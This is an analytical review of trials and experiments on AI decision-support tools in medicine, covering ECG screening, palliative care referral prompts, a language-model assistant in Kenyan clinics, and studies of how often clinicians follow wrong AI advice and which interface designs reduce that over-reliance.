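*Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* (Ahmed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) combined EAGLE and the Taiwan trial with a third trial, from Nigeria. Across 37,467 participants, AI-assisted reading raised the chance of a new diagnosis by 36% (95% confidence interval 12% to 64%). Clinicians would need to screen about 204 patients to make one extra diagnosis, close to EAGLE's rate of five per 1,000.

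The Nigerian trial fits poorly here. Its 1,195 participants were pregnant or had recently given birth, and the tool included a digital stethoscope. The protocol required an echocardiogram at the start for everyone in the intervention group, so no clinician had to respond to a prompt. Ahmed and colleagues left this trial out when they compared echocardiogram referrals but kept it in the main analysis. Because the trial is small, a rough recalculation without it gives nearly the same result.

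Ahmed and colleagues also had to adjust for EAGLE having randomised teams. Patients of the same team tend to receive similar care, so they provide less information than the same number of patients from different teams. Ahmed and colleagues divided EAGLE's sample size by 1.85, treating it as a trial of 45 clusters with about 500 patients each. But EAGLE randomised 120 teams with an average of about 190 patients, for which the same formula gives 1.32. The mistake makes the pooled estimate look less precise than it is.

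The review rates the certainty of the evidence on diagnoses as high in its text but low in its table. Only the low rating is explained. The table marks the evidence down once because clinicians in all three trials knew whether they had the tool, and again because the trials differed in their limits, follow-up periods and equipment. However, clinicians can't be blinded to a prompt they are supposed to read, and an echocardiogram measures the ejection fraction fairly objectively once somebody has ordered it. It seems reasonably well established that these tools lead to more diagnoses in the two settings with large trials.

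Ahmed and colleagues' comparison of positive predictive values is also misleading. They give 34.2% for the Taiwan trial and about 19.5% for EAGLE, but the first is the share of *scanned* patients with a low ejection fraction and the second is the share of *all flagged* patients who received a diagnosis. Among scanned patients, the shares are 34% for the Taiwan trial and about 39% for EAGLE, so EAGLE's flags were, if anything, slightly more reliable.

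The pooled data show no significant rise in echocardiograms (risk ratio 1.02). This average obscures the effect on flagged patients, because more than 90% of patients had a negative result. In EAGLE, the large increase among the 6% of patients who were flagged adds only seven scans per 1,000 patients overall to an existing 182.

These results do not establish that the prompts help patients live longer or stay out of hospital. Bollmann and colleagues note that neither large trial was designed to detect such benefits. Treatment for a low ejection fraction works, which gives some reason for optimism, but patients diagnosed through a prompt may have milder disease than those in the drug trials, or might have received the same diagnosis a few months later. Two further trials of ECG algorithms, AIM ECG-AI and ELEGANT, had not reported results when Ahmed and colleagues updated their search in September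 2026.

### Twelve names a day

Both ECG tools showed their message to the doctor responsible for the patient. In a trial of referrals to palliative care, which treats the symptoms and distress of serious illness, Mayo Clinic sent the algorithm's output to palliative care specialists first.

*Improving time to palliative care review with predictive modeling* (Wilson, Philpot and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that gave every inpatient a score from 0 to 100 for the need for palliative care. Each weekday, a human operator reviewed the patients with the highest scores, removed those who were unsuitable, and emailed the palliative care team 12 names, with each patient's score and the main factors behind it. The researchers chose 12 to match the number of patients the team could handle.

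A palliative care clinician then judged whether each patient would benefit. If she agreed with the model and the patient was on a ward using the tool, her team approached the patient's own doctors and suggested a referral. By then, two people had filtered the model's choices. The doctors could decline, but a suggestion from a specialist colleague is harder to overlook than an email.

The trial had a stepped-wedge design. Twelve nursing units in two hospitals began with usual care and switched to the tool in stages, in random order, until all were using it. This design lets researchers compare each unit before and after its switch, and also with units that haven't yet switched. They must also account for other changes over time, and this trial ran from August 2019 to November 2020, into the first year of the covid-19 pandemic.

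The specialists' daily list could include patients on wards that hadn't yet switched. The palliative care team assessed these patients too but didn't approach their doctors. The trial therefore tests the effect of the suggestion itself more directly than comparing wards with and without the software would.

*Effect of an Artificial Intelligence Decision Support Tool on Palliative Care Referral* (2023), by the same research group, reports that the trial's rate of palliative care consultations was 44% higher with the tool (interval 11% to 92%). When planning the trial, Wilson and colleagues assumed that about 18% of eligible patients would get a consultation without the tool. At that rate, a 44% rise means about eight more consultations per 100 patients.

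Patients in the tool group also had 25% lower odds of readmission to hospital at 60 days and 28% lower odds at 90 days. If real, this would be a benefit that neither ECG trial has shown. But the researchers call the finding exploratory, and the protocol had named readmission within 30 days as the outcome to examine. Their analysis also covered only 1,717 of the 2,544 randomised patients. Such losses can undo the balance that randomisation creates if they differ between the groups.

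The BE-a-PAL trial produced a larger change by making palliative care referral the default, so it went ahead if the doctor did nothing. An algorithm identified people with advanced cancer who qualified. Winship Cancer Institute's *Algorithm-based approach improves access to palliative care* describes the system as part of the electronic health record. According to CancerNetwork's *Intervention Increases Palliative Cancer Care Consultations/Lowers EOL Care* (2025), 43.9% of patients in the intervention group had a palliative care visit, compared with 8.3% of the control group. Fewer patients in the intervention group received cancer drugs near the end of life.

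The patients and starting rates in BE-a-PAL and the Mayo trial differ too much for a direct comparison, but BE-a-PAL's increase of more than 35 percentage points is far larger than any the suggestions achieved. BE-a-PAL is better evidence about defaults than about how persuasive a prompt can be, because a patient still gets an appointment when the doctor ignores a default referral, but gets no scan when the doctor ignores an email.

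### AI Consult in Nairobi

The tools discussed so far each look for one condition or one kind of need. AI Consult, which Penda Health uses in its primary care clinics in Kenya, is built on OpenAI's language models and can comment on almost any visit. The clinician types her notes, diagnosis and plan as usual. The software checks them in the background and interrupts her only if it finds a serious concern.

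An earlier version of Penda Health's tool gave suggestions only when the clinician asked for help. The suggestions were accurate, but few clinicians used the tool because asking interrupted their work (Thitu, 2025, *How Penda Health Leverages AI to Enhance Clinical Safety*). QMR, the 1980s program that left the doctor in control, also depended on doctors being willing to ask.

Penda's clinicians are mostly clinical officers, who see patients on their own much as nurse practitioners do. In an interview for Michigan Public (2026), one of them, Njeri, described hearing a whoosh in an infant's chest through her stethoscope. She credits AI Consult with her decision to refer him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect and started treatment. "That's something I would have missed on any other day," she said. Her account is a good example of how such a tool might help, but one clinician's memory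 of one visit can't show how often it does.

OpenAI and Penda published the first large evaluation in July 2025. It covered nearly 40,000 visits to 15 clinics, according to Devex's *Africa's AI health moment is here*. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) reports that clinicians with the AI Consult tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. All the clinicians who answered a survey thought the tool had improved their care, and three-quarters called the effect substantial. The gains required an active effort to get clinicians to use it. Both organisations had an interest in a good result. Also, an error in a diagnosis or treatment plan doesn't always harm the patient.

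*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* describes a later randomised trial of patients' outcomes. Between April and July 2025, researchers assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without the tool. They enrolled 9,691 patients and counted treatment failures within 14 days, with experts reviewing the cases. Before the results were in, one of the investigators told GeekWire (*PATH launches landmark AI study in Africa*) that the question was whether fewer people would come back with unresolved symptoms, go to hospital as an emergency or die.

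Treatment failure rates did not differ significantly in a trial of AI Consult. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others, according to ReachMD. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* describes the tool as safe and reports better notes and clinical decisions. ReachMD also reports lower antibiotic-related spending with the tool.

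The two Penda studies conflict less than they might seem to, because the trial was too small to detect a modest effect on treatment failures. Only about 200 patients had one. If AI Consult cut treatment failures by 16%, in line with its effect on diagnostic errors, the rate would fall from 2.0% to about 1.7%. Researchers would need about 28,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop, and more after adjusting for each officer seeing many patients. The trial had about 5,000 per group. Without that adjustment, a rough interval around its result runs from 0.4 percentage points fewer failures with the tool to 0.8 points more. This rules out a dramatic effect in either direction, but a modest benefit or harm remains possible.

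A less favourable interpretation is that many of the errors AI Consult prevents make no difference to the patient. Many illnesses seen in primary care clear up whatever the clinician does, and some of the others last longer than a 14-day follow-up. If Njeri had sent the infant with the heart defect home, he might well have had no problems for two weeks and been counted as a success.

The published summaries of the Penda trial also do not report the effect of prompts about tests and referrals separately. AI Consult comments on diagnoses and drugs as well, and the main result combines the effects of all this advice. If an unhelpful comment on a prescription offset a useful prompt to refer a child, the treatment failure rate would not reveal either effect.

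### The wider record in primary care

In *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*, Naye, Ouellet and colleagues (2026) searched for every study that compared such a tool with usual care or older software. Among more than 4,000 records, they found 11 studies, including EAGLE. Only four were experiments, and the other seven used weaker comparisons, such as the same clinic before and after it introduced the tool.

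These results resemble those of the trials above. The tools helped most consistently with structured tasks such as screening and referral, where the software looks for something definite and the clinician has an obvious next step. Effects on patients' health were few and inconsistent, especially where the decision involved several conditions or depended on what the patient wanted. All 11 studies took place in North America or Europe, and the search ended in June 2025, before the Penda trial had finished.

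Naye and colleagues rated the risk of bias as high in all four experiments. For those that randomised groups of clinicians, as EAGLE did, the concerns included how patients entered the study and how researchers measured the outcome. EAGLE's clinicians knew about the tool before many of their patients had an ECG. If having the tool changed which patients they sent for an ECG, the two groups of patients would no longer be comparable. EAGLE could also count a patient as having a low ejection fraction only if somebody looked for it. These problems could exaggerate EAGLE's effect, but they don't easily explain why the increase in scans was concentrated among flagged patients.

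Researchers specified in advance which harms they would look for in only two of the 11 studies, and most of the safety findings they reported were technical faults or patient-reported side effects. No study reported how often clinicians agreed with the software, overrode it or relied on it. EAGLE's scanning rates are the closest measure, but a clinician who didn't order a scan may have sensibly put the patient's liver failure first, or may never have opened the email. An order for a scan also doesn't show whether the clinician weighed the advice or simply accepted it.

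## How often do clinicians follow AI advice that is wrong?

Researchers test whether clinicians weigh advice or simply accept it by mixing wrong advice with right advice and seeing which answers change. In almost all these experiments, the advice is a diagnosis or a rating, so the results don't apply directly to prompts to order a test or consult a specialist. The rate at which clinicians follow wrong advice also varies widely between experiments, partly because each one compares wrong advice with something different.

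### Twelve wrong suggestions in forty

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with help from what they presented as an AI system. The radiologists gave each mammogram a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious the image looks. The system suggested the correct category for all of the first 10 mammograms and a wrong one for 12 of the next 40.

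Inexperienced radiologists reading mammograms chose the correct category 79.7% of the time when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones. Inexperienced radiologists were also more likely than the others to follow a suggestion that rated the mammogram as more suspicious than it was.

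The first figure in each pair is the radiologists' accuracy with correct advice, not their normal accuracy. The 60-point gap for inexperienced readers therefore combines the help they got from correct suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. These readers were right in 19.8% of cases with wrong advice, but they may have followed the advice in fewer than the other 80.2%, since a radiologist who rejects the suggested category can still pick another wrong one.

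In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) warns against applying these figures to routine screening. The AI was simulated, no patient's care depended on the answers, and errors were far more common than in systems in clinical use.

Another problem is that the opening run of correct advice gave the radiologists good reason to overestimate the system's accuracy. A system that is wrong 30% of the time, as this one was in the second set, would get 10 mammograms right in a row less than 3% of the time, compared with about 60% for a system that is wrong 5% of the time. Some of what looks like blind trust may therefore have been a sensible conclusion from misleading evidence.

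Wrong advice could do much less total harm in practice if it is rarer than it was in the experiment. Across all 40 mammograms, the inexperienced radiologists' accuracy works out at about 62%. It would be about 77% if only 5% of the suggestions were wrong and they responded to each suggestion in the same way. But people who see an error only once a month may stop looking for errors, so a radiologist could be more likely to follow any particular wrong suggestion than in the experiment.

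### Both kinds of error, by experience

*Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues, 2025) included the comparison that the mammography experiment lacked. The researchers showed 21 photographs of eardrums to 259 people in Sweden (33 general practitioners, 148 doctors training in general practice and 78 medical students). Each person had 30 seconds to decide whether an eardrum was normal, was acutely infected, or had fluid behind it without an acute infection.

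The participants then saw the same photographs in a new order, this time with a probability for each diagnosis. They didn't know that one of the researchers had made up the probabilities. The highest probability went to the right diagnosis for 18 photographs and to a wrong one for three. Overall accuracy rose from 64% to 75%.

| Clinical experience | AI right: alone | AI right: with AI | AI wrong: alone | AI wrong: with AI |
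|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 69% | 83% | 35% | 17% |
| 5 years or less | 64% | 81% | 40% | 24% |
| 6 to 10 years | 67% | 83% | 42% | 27% |
| 11 years or more | 71% | 87% | 56% | 36% |
| Everyone | 67% | 83% | 41% | 25% |

With the AI, participants were right 83% of the time when its advice was right and 25% of the time when its advice was wrong. This 58-point gap is about as large as the one for the less experienced radiologists. But accuracy already differed by 26 points before participants saw any advice, because the three photographs with wrong advice were harder. Right advice raised accuracy by 16 points, and wrong advice lowered it by 16. Dratsch and colleagues did not have the same radiologists read the mammograms without suggestions, so part of the gap they found might also have existed without the AI.

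Hedman and colleagues also found that when the AI was wrong, participants who had been right alone switched to a wrong answer in 174 of 322 cases (54%). When the AI was right, participants who had been wrong alone still gave a wrong answer in 746 of 1,530 cases (49%). Participants were nearly as likely to dismiss correct advice as to follow wrong advice, but dismissing correct advice led to far more errors because the AI was usually right.

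The second percentage may be too high. The counts imply that participants were right 78% of the time when the AI was right, but the accuracy table gives 83%. If the table is correct and all the discrepancy comes from these cases, participants dismissed correct advice about a third of the time. Some of the switching was also inconsistency, since participants changed to a wrong answer 9% of the time even when the AI agreed with their correct first answer.

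Experience helped slightly. After wrong advice, physicians with at least 11 years' experience abandoned about 47% of their correct answers, compared with about 55% for those with five years or less (the ratios of wrong switches to correct refusals were 0.9 and 1.2). Right advice improved the experienced physicians' accuracy by 16 points, about as much as it improved everyone else's, so they weren't ignoring the AI in general. They also had more correct answers to begin with.

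The AI's advice always came with the second viewing of the photographs, and no group viewed them twice without it. Some of the improvement could therefore have come from the second look, which would make right advice seem more helpful and wrong advice less harmful than they were.

Physicians may also underuse language models. Sánchez describes a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through complex written cases. Those who could consult GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those using ordinary reference sources, and the confidence interval for the difference ran from −4 to 8 points. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so physicians would probably have done better by copying its answers than by reasoning with its help. The trial didn't measure why physicians using GPT-4 scored lower than the model alone. They may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted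 their first impression, or asked poor questions and never seen the model's best answers.

### Explanations, training and language models

Explaining an AI's predictions may not help clinicians notice when they are wrong. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians' accuracy was 73% without AI and fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased model. When they also saw an explanation of each prediction, accuracy fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two drops was small enough to be due to chance.

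*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* describes a similar test with a language model. When the model gave a biased response, physicians' second answers often stayed the same or got worse, and showing them the model's reasoning didn't reduce the effect. The size of the effect is very uncertain, since the interval for the odds ratio runs from about 7 to nearly 7,000.

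Explanations may fail partly because evaluating them takes the same knowledge as making the diagnosis. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that medical students deferred to incorrect AI advice more than experienced doctors did. Xu, one of the researchers, suggests that experts can check an explanation against what they already know, while less experienced users may treat the explanation as further evidence for the advice.

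Training doesn't reliably prevent clinicians from following wrong AI advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a trial in Pakistan in mid-2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to instruct them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, and could also use their usual reference sources. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

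The group given error-free recommendations named the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the group whose recommendations included errors. After adjustment, the difference was 18.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 10.0 to 26.6). About 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

The 76.1% averages three cases with planted errors and three without. If the second group did as well as the first on the three sound cases, it was right about 62% of the time on the other three. On that assumption, physicians usually reached the right diagnosis despite the bad advice, but their error rate rose from about 10% to 38%. Sánchez points out that the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped, but it does show that physicians can still be misled after such a course, even when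 they are free to ignore the AI. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes the same team's later trial of an interface nudge.

The trial's main outcome is unusual because it included the recommended diagnostic steps. Three physicians, who didn't know which group they were marking, scored these steps along with the list of possible diagnoses and the evidence for and against them. The average score was 84.9% without planted errors and 73.3% with them. Because the score combines all three parts, it is unclear whether the choices of tests got worse.

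### When the patients' recovery contradicts the AI

In the experiments so far, participants could only recognize wrong advice from their own knowledge. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, also showed physicians what happened to their patients. They recruited 241 people who said they worked as doctors through an online survey platform. Excluding those who failed attention checks left 105 in one experiment and 118 in another. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as less sensitive. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

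The labels had no bearing on whether patients recovered. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct answer was 50 in the first experiment, because the drug raised the recovery rate by 50 percentage points, and 0 in the second.

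| Experiment and label | Share given the drug | Average rating | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective drug, "high" | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| Effective drug, "low" | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug, "high" | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Useless drug, "low" | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

The physicians didn't always follow the labels. In the first experiment, they gave the drug to more than half of the patients whom the AI had marked as unlikely to benefit, and their average rating for that group was almost exactly right. But they overestimated the drug for the other group by nearly 20 points. Only the first experiment measured physicians' opinions of the AI's reliability, and those opinions had no significant effect on how often they gave the drug.

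The physicians' error is harder to excuse in the second experiment. On average, a physician gave the useless drug to about 11 of the 30 "low" patients and saw about 13 of the 19 untreated patients recover. Physicians therefore had the comparison they needed to judge the drug, but they still rated it at 47 on average.

Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the labels might have been reasonable at first. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, had no information about a patient apart from the label, and may have assumed that somebody had validated the AI. These reasons justify the early decisions better than they justify the ratings, which the physicians gave after seeing all 60 outcomes. In practice, a doctor would have a medical history to consult and more than two options.

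The experiments also had no group that received the same labels from another source. The same team had earlier found this pattern among internet users with labels that weren't explicitly attributed to AI, so the label alone may cause it. Sánchez cites similar evidence from *Do as AI say*, a 2021 study in which physicians read eight cases and received advice that appeared to come from either an AI or a human expert. Wrong advice lowered their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. If the source makes little difference, consulting a human specialist doesn't remove the risk that a clinician will follow wrong advice, though the specialist may be wrong less often.

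Prompts give clinicians a similarly lopsided experience. Suppose a tool flags patients for heart scans at random, and 10% of all patients have a weak heart. A physician who scans 50 of 100 flagged patients and 5 of 100 unflagged ones will find about five weak hearts in the first group and probably none or one in the second. The prompts will seem to have worked, although they carry no information. She could discover this by comparing the share of scans that found a weak heart in each group, but five unprompted scans are too few for that comparison.

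### Detection after the AI is switched off

Clinicians who get used to AI advice may also do worse without it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in colonoscopy at four Polish centres. The doctor examines the bowel with a camera, and the AI software marks possible polyps on the screen. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

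The study compared examinations that 19 experienced endoscopists did without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. According to Sánchez, they found an adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After the researchers adjusted for other factors, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower in the later period.

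Some people interpret this as loss of skill, or "deskilling". An endoscopist who has relied on the software to point out polyps might become worse at searching for them. But nobody randomised the examinations, and the centres used AI for some patients in the second period. If they tended to use it for patients more likely to have adenomas, the remaining patients would have had a lower detection rate even if nobody's skill had changed. Sánchez mentions changes in the mix of patients, seasonal variation and existing trends as possible explanations.

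The confidence interval is also probably too narrow. It is close to what a calculation would give if the 1,443 examinations were independent, but 19 people performed them, so a change in the habits of a few could move the overall rate.

Even if AI caused the fall, the endoscopists may have searched less carefully rather than lost skill, either because examinations without AI had come to seem less important or because the centres had changed how they organised the work. A reminder might be enough to restore their attention, whereas regaining lost skill would take practice. Three months of data can't show which happened or how long the effect lasts.

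Sánchez cites two randomised trials in which the software raised the detection rate by about 9 and 14 percentage points while it was in use. If a clinic saw gains of that size with AI and the Polish loss without it, its overall detection rate would rise once it used AI for more than 30% to 40% of its examinations. Detection would still be lower than before in patients examined without AI.

The colonoscopy software is itself a kind of prompt, because it marks a place to look and leaves the doctor to decide what is there. If the Polish result does reflect AI use, clinicians can come to depend on a prompt to start looking even when they make the final judgement themselves.

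### Needless tests and missing prompts

*Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease consultation, cites a study of automated ECG readings that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted about a quarter of these readings, and 10% of the cases led to unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm or blood clotting. This acceptance rate is lower than in most of the experiments, and it comes from the care of real patients. If the software had instead suggested asking a cardiologist to check the tracing, the same mistake would usually have wasted a few minutes of the specialist's time.

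With a prompt, an error of commission is usually an unnecessary test or consultation, though an unnecessary biopsy can injure the patient. A wrong prompt can also misdirect the investigation. If a message about a possible weak heart leads the physician to send the breathless 68-year-old for a scan before considering her fever, it may delay treatment for her pneumonia.

Inexperienced clinicians seem most likely to follow false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in arteries that can burst), with and without AI marks. On scans where the AI had marked something harmless, inexperienced readers gave the lowest suspicion rating in 19 of 30 readings without the marks, but in only 7 of 30 with them. Very experienced readers gave that rating in 19 of 30 readings both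 times. A suspected aneurysm would normally lead to more tests, so a hospital whose prompts go mainly to junior doctors could expect more needless testing.

Few experiments have directly tested AI advice about ordering tests or making referrals. Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, asked 21 clinicians whether they would consider referring children for an autism evaluation. The software underlined relevant behaviours in each child's record and suggested whether the child met the criteria for autism. When the suggestion was wrong, trainees made the right decision 0% of the time and fully trained clinicians 67%. The percentages in the paper are consistent with only four such decisions by trainees and six by the others, too few to establish how common the problem is. But the results suggest that clinicians can accept a wrong suggestion about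 referral as readily as one about a diagnosis.

A missing prompt may be more dangerous than a wrong one, because it leaves the clinician with nothing to check. Taib and colleagues (2026) tested the effect in mammography by tracking the eyes of ten breast-screening readers in the UK's National Health Service as they interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI marks. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, reports that the test set included 14 cancers that the AI had missed and 14 false alarms.

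Sánchez reports that the readers' median sensitivity for the cancers the AI missed was 71% without AI and 39% with it. A typical reader would have found about 10 of these 14 cancers alone and five or six with AI. Although the readers had to look at every mammogram, the absence of a mark still seems to have changed what they saw. The study was small, and AI errors were much more common in it than they would be in screening.

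An effect of this size could cancel the benefit of a prompt. Of the 1,000 breathless patients in the first section, 190 have a weak heart, and the tool flags 120 of these and misses 70. In EAGLE, the emails raised the share of flagged patients who had a scan by 11.5 percentage points. The same rise among the 120 would find about 14 more weak hearts. If physicians took the absence of a prompt as reassurance, and the share of the other 70 they scanned fell by 20 percentage points, they would miss 14 patients they would otherwise have found, which would cancel the gain. A fall of 32 points, like the one in the mammography study, would raise that number to 22.

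The clinical trials give some reason to think the real effect is smaller. EAGLE increased diagnoses overall, so any false reassurance there can't have outweighed the benefit. In the Taiwan trial, doctors scanned unflagged patients about as often with the alert system as without it. A radiologist sees the AI's marks, or their absence, on every image, whereas a ward doctor who gets no alert may not be thinking about the software at all. She may be more easily reassured if the tool displays "low risk" on every unflagged patient's record.

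## Does suggesting a next step, instead of an answer, reduce over-reliance?

Next-step prompts might reduce over-reliance because they suggest a test whose result isn't known yet, rather than a diagnosis the clinician could copy. If so, when an algorithm is wrong about a patient, clinicians who receive a suggested test should reach the wrong diagnosis less often than those who receive the algorithm's diagnosis.

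Of every 1,000 breathless patients, the ECG tool wrongly flags 73 as having a low ejection fraction. If physicians accepted half of those labels, they would misdiagnose about 36 patients. If they instead scanned all 73, and the scan gave a false positive for 5% of them, they would misdiagnose about four.

How much a suggested test reduces over-reliance depends on the quality of the test. Suppose the only follow-up available were a blood test with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, with errors independent of the ECG's. A flagged patient with a negative result would still have a 27% chance of a low ejection fraction. The physician would have to decide how much weight to give a result that disagreed with the software, and she could over-rely on the software at that point. She can also accept the suggested test without considering others, and so never order the scan that would have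 found a clot in the lung.

A direct experiment would randomly assign clinicians to see either "low ejection fraction" or "consider an echocardiogram" from the same algorithm, with the same errors on the same patients. Because many physicians would confirm a label before treating, it would also need a third group who saw the label and could get a scan as easily as the group with the prompt. If those two groups ordered scans equally often, the wording would have made no difference. Experiments that vary other features of the advice, such as when it appears, give only indirect evidence, but the designs they test are also meant to make the machine's answer harder to copy.

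### Thinking before seeing the answer

Cognitive forcing is an interface step that makes the user think before accepting advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three versions with 199 online participants who were choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Some had to make their own choice before seeing the AI's, some had to wait for it, and some had to click to request it. These participants followed wrong advice less often than those who saw the advice and an explanation straight away. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most.

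The participants weren't clinicians, and they had to keep using the software even if it annoyed them, while a busy doctor can often stop. Penda Health's first tool also helped only when clinicians asked, and few did.

The most common forcing step in medical experiments is to have clinicians record their own opinion before they see the AI's. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays for abnormalities. In one workflow, they saw the AI's findings and confidence scores immediately. In the other, they entered a provisional reading first. Radiologists who entered a reading first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and took about the same time as the others. When they disagreed with the AI, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion, which would be a drawback in a tool meant to encourage consultation.

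Reducing agreement with the AI across the board can do more harm than good. Suppose a radiologist and the software disagree on 100 images, and the software is right on 70 of them, the radiologist on 20 and neither on 10. If a forcing step makes her keep her own answer on ten more of these images, spread evenly, she keeps two correct answers she would have given up and rejects seven she should have accepted. The AI in the veterinary study was more accurate than the radiologists, but they gained only slightly from it overall, which Fogliato and colleagues attributed to over-reliance on its errors.

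*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared showing physicians an AI's opinion before and after they gave their own. Seventy American physicians, 39 of them still in training, worked through written cases with a version of GPT-4. It was instructed to analyse each case itself, then set out where it and the physician agreed and disagreed, with the evidence for and against each diagnosis. Twenty-seven physicians saw the software's diagnoses and suggested next steps before giving their own. The other 43 answered first, using ordinary reference sources, then saw the software's analysis and could revise their answers.

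Average scores were 75% without AI, 82% when the physician answered first and 85% when the software did. The difference between the two AI groups could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6 points). However, on the part of the score that covered the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who saw the software's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher (interval 1.1 to 16). This suggests that holding back the AI's opinion may not improve a doctor's choice of test. The result needs repeating, because it was one of several comparisons in a trial that the researchers call exploratory.

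Everett and colleagues didn't plant errors in the advice, so their trial can't measure how often physicians followed bad suggestions. The closest evidence comes from the physicians who answered before seeing the AI's analysis. After they saw it, their score for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12, usually by a single point.

Who answered first also affected the software's output. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the physician's initial diagnoses appeared in the software's list 48% of the time when the physician had answered first, but 3% of the time when the software had. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%. The physicians' answers seem to have influenced GPT-4 more than its answers influenced them. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) describes the same influence in simulations with eight language models, where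 a clinician's list of diagnoses or plan for tests could make the model's advice better or worse. Because a model influenced by a clinician's answer is a poor check on it, developers could run the model before it receives that answer and show the output afterwards.

### Evidence or a list instead of a verdict

Tim Miller, a computer scientist (not the Miller who worked on INTERNIST-1), proposed a different remedy in *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). He argued that users should choose which hypotheses to consider, and that decision-support software should supply the evidence for and against each one instead of recommending an answer and defending it. A physician who suspected pneumonia could see that the fever supported it and the swollen ankles did not. QMR offered something similar in the 1980s.

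The approach fits next-step prompts because a gap in the evidence for a hypothesis is a natural reason to order a test. One weakness is that a physician who never thinks of a blood clot won't ask for the evidence about one, so the software has to be able to add hypotheses. Everett and colleagues' system did so, and its output included criticism of both the physician's diagnoses and its own. But both groups of physicians used that feature, so the trial doesn't show how much it contributed.

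Listing several possible diagnoses instead of giving one doesn't seem to be enough to prevent over-reliance. The correct diagnosis is more likely to be somewhere on a list of three than at the top, and the clinician has to choose among them. But in the Swedish eardrum experiment, where the three probabilities amounted to a ranked list, participants still often gave up a correct answer for a wrong one at the top. Longer lists would make copying harder, but would also give less help to a clinician who doesn't know how to tell the diagnoses apart. Adding the test that distinguishes them would help that clinician.

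### How the software did on similar patients

Some designs show the answer and help the clinician judge when to believe it. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) compared several of these designs with 272 adults recruited online. Participants guessed whether a Californian earned more than $80,000 a year, a task that required no medical knowledge. One group worked without AI, and the others saw predictions from a model that was right 80% of the time. Of those, one group saw only the prediction, while the rest also saw either the model's overall accuracy, its confidence in each prediction, or its accuracy for similar people.

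To calculate the last figure, the researchers trained a second, simpler model on the first model's mistakes. It sorted people into groups, and participants saw how often the AI had been right about the person's group. A hospital could do the same for patients. For example, it would help a radiologist reading an older woman's mammogram to know that the model in the CoDoC study produced more false alarms than human readers among women over 70.

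*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the 272-participant study to physicians. According to the paper, telling participants the AI's overall accuracy didn't improve their decisions, but telling them its accuracy on similar cases did, especially when the AI was wrong but confident. Participants made better decisions without reporting that they understood the system better.

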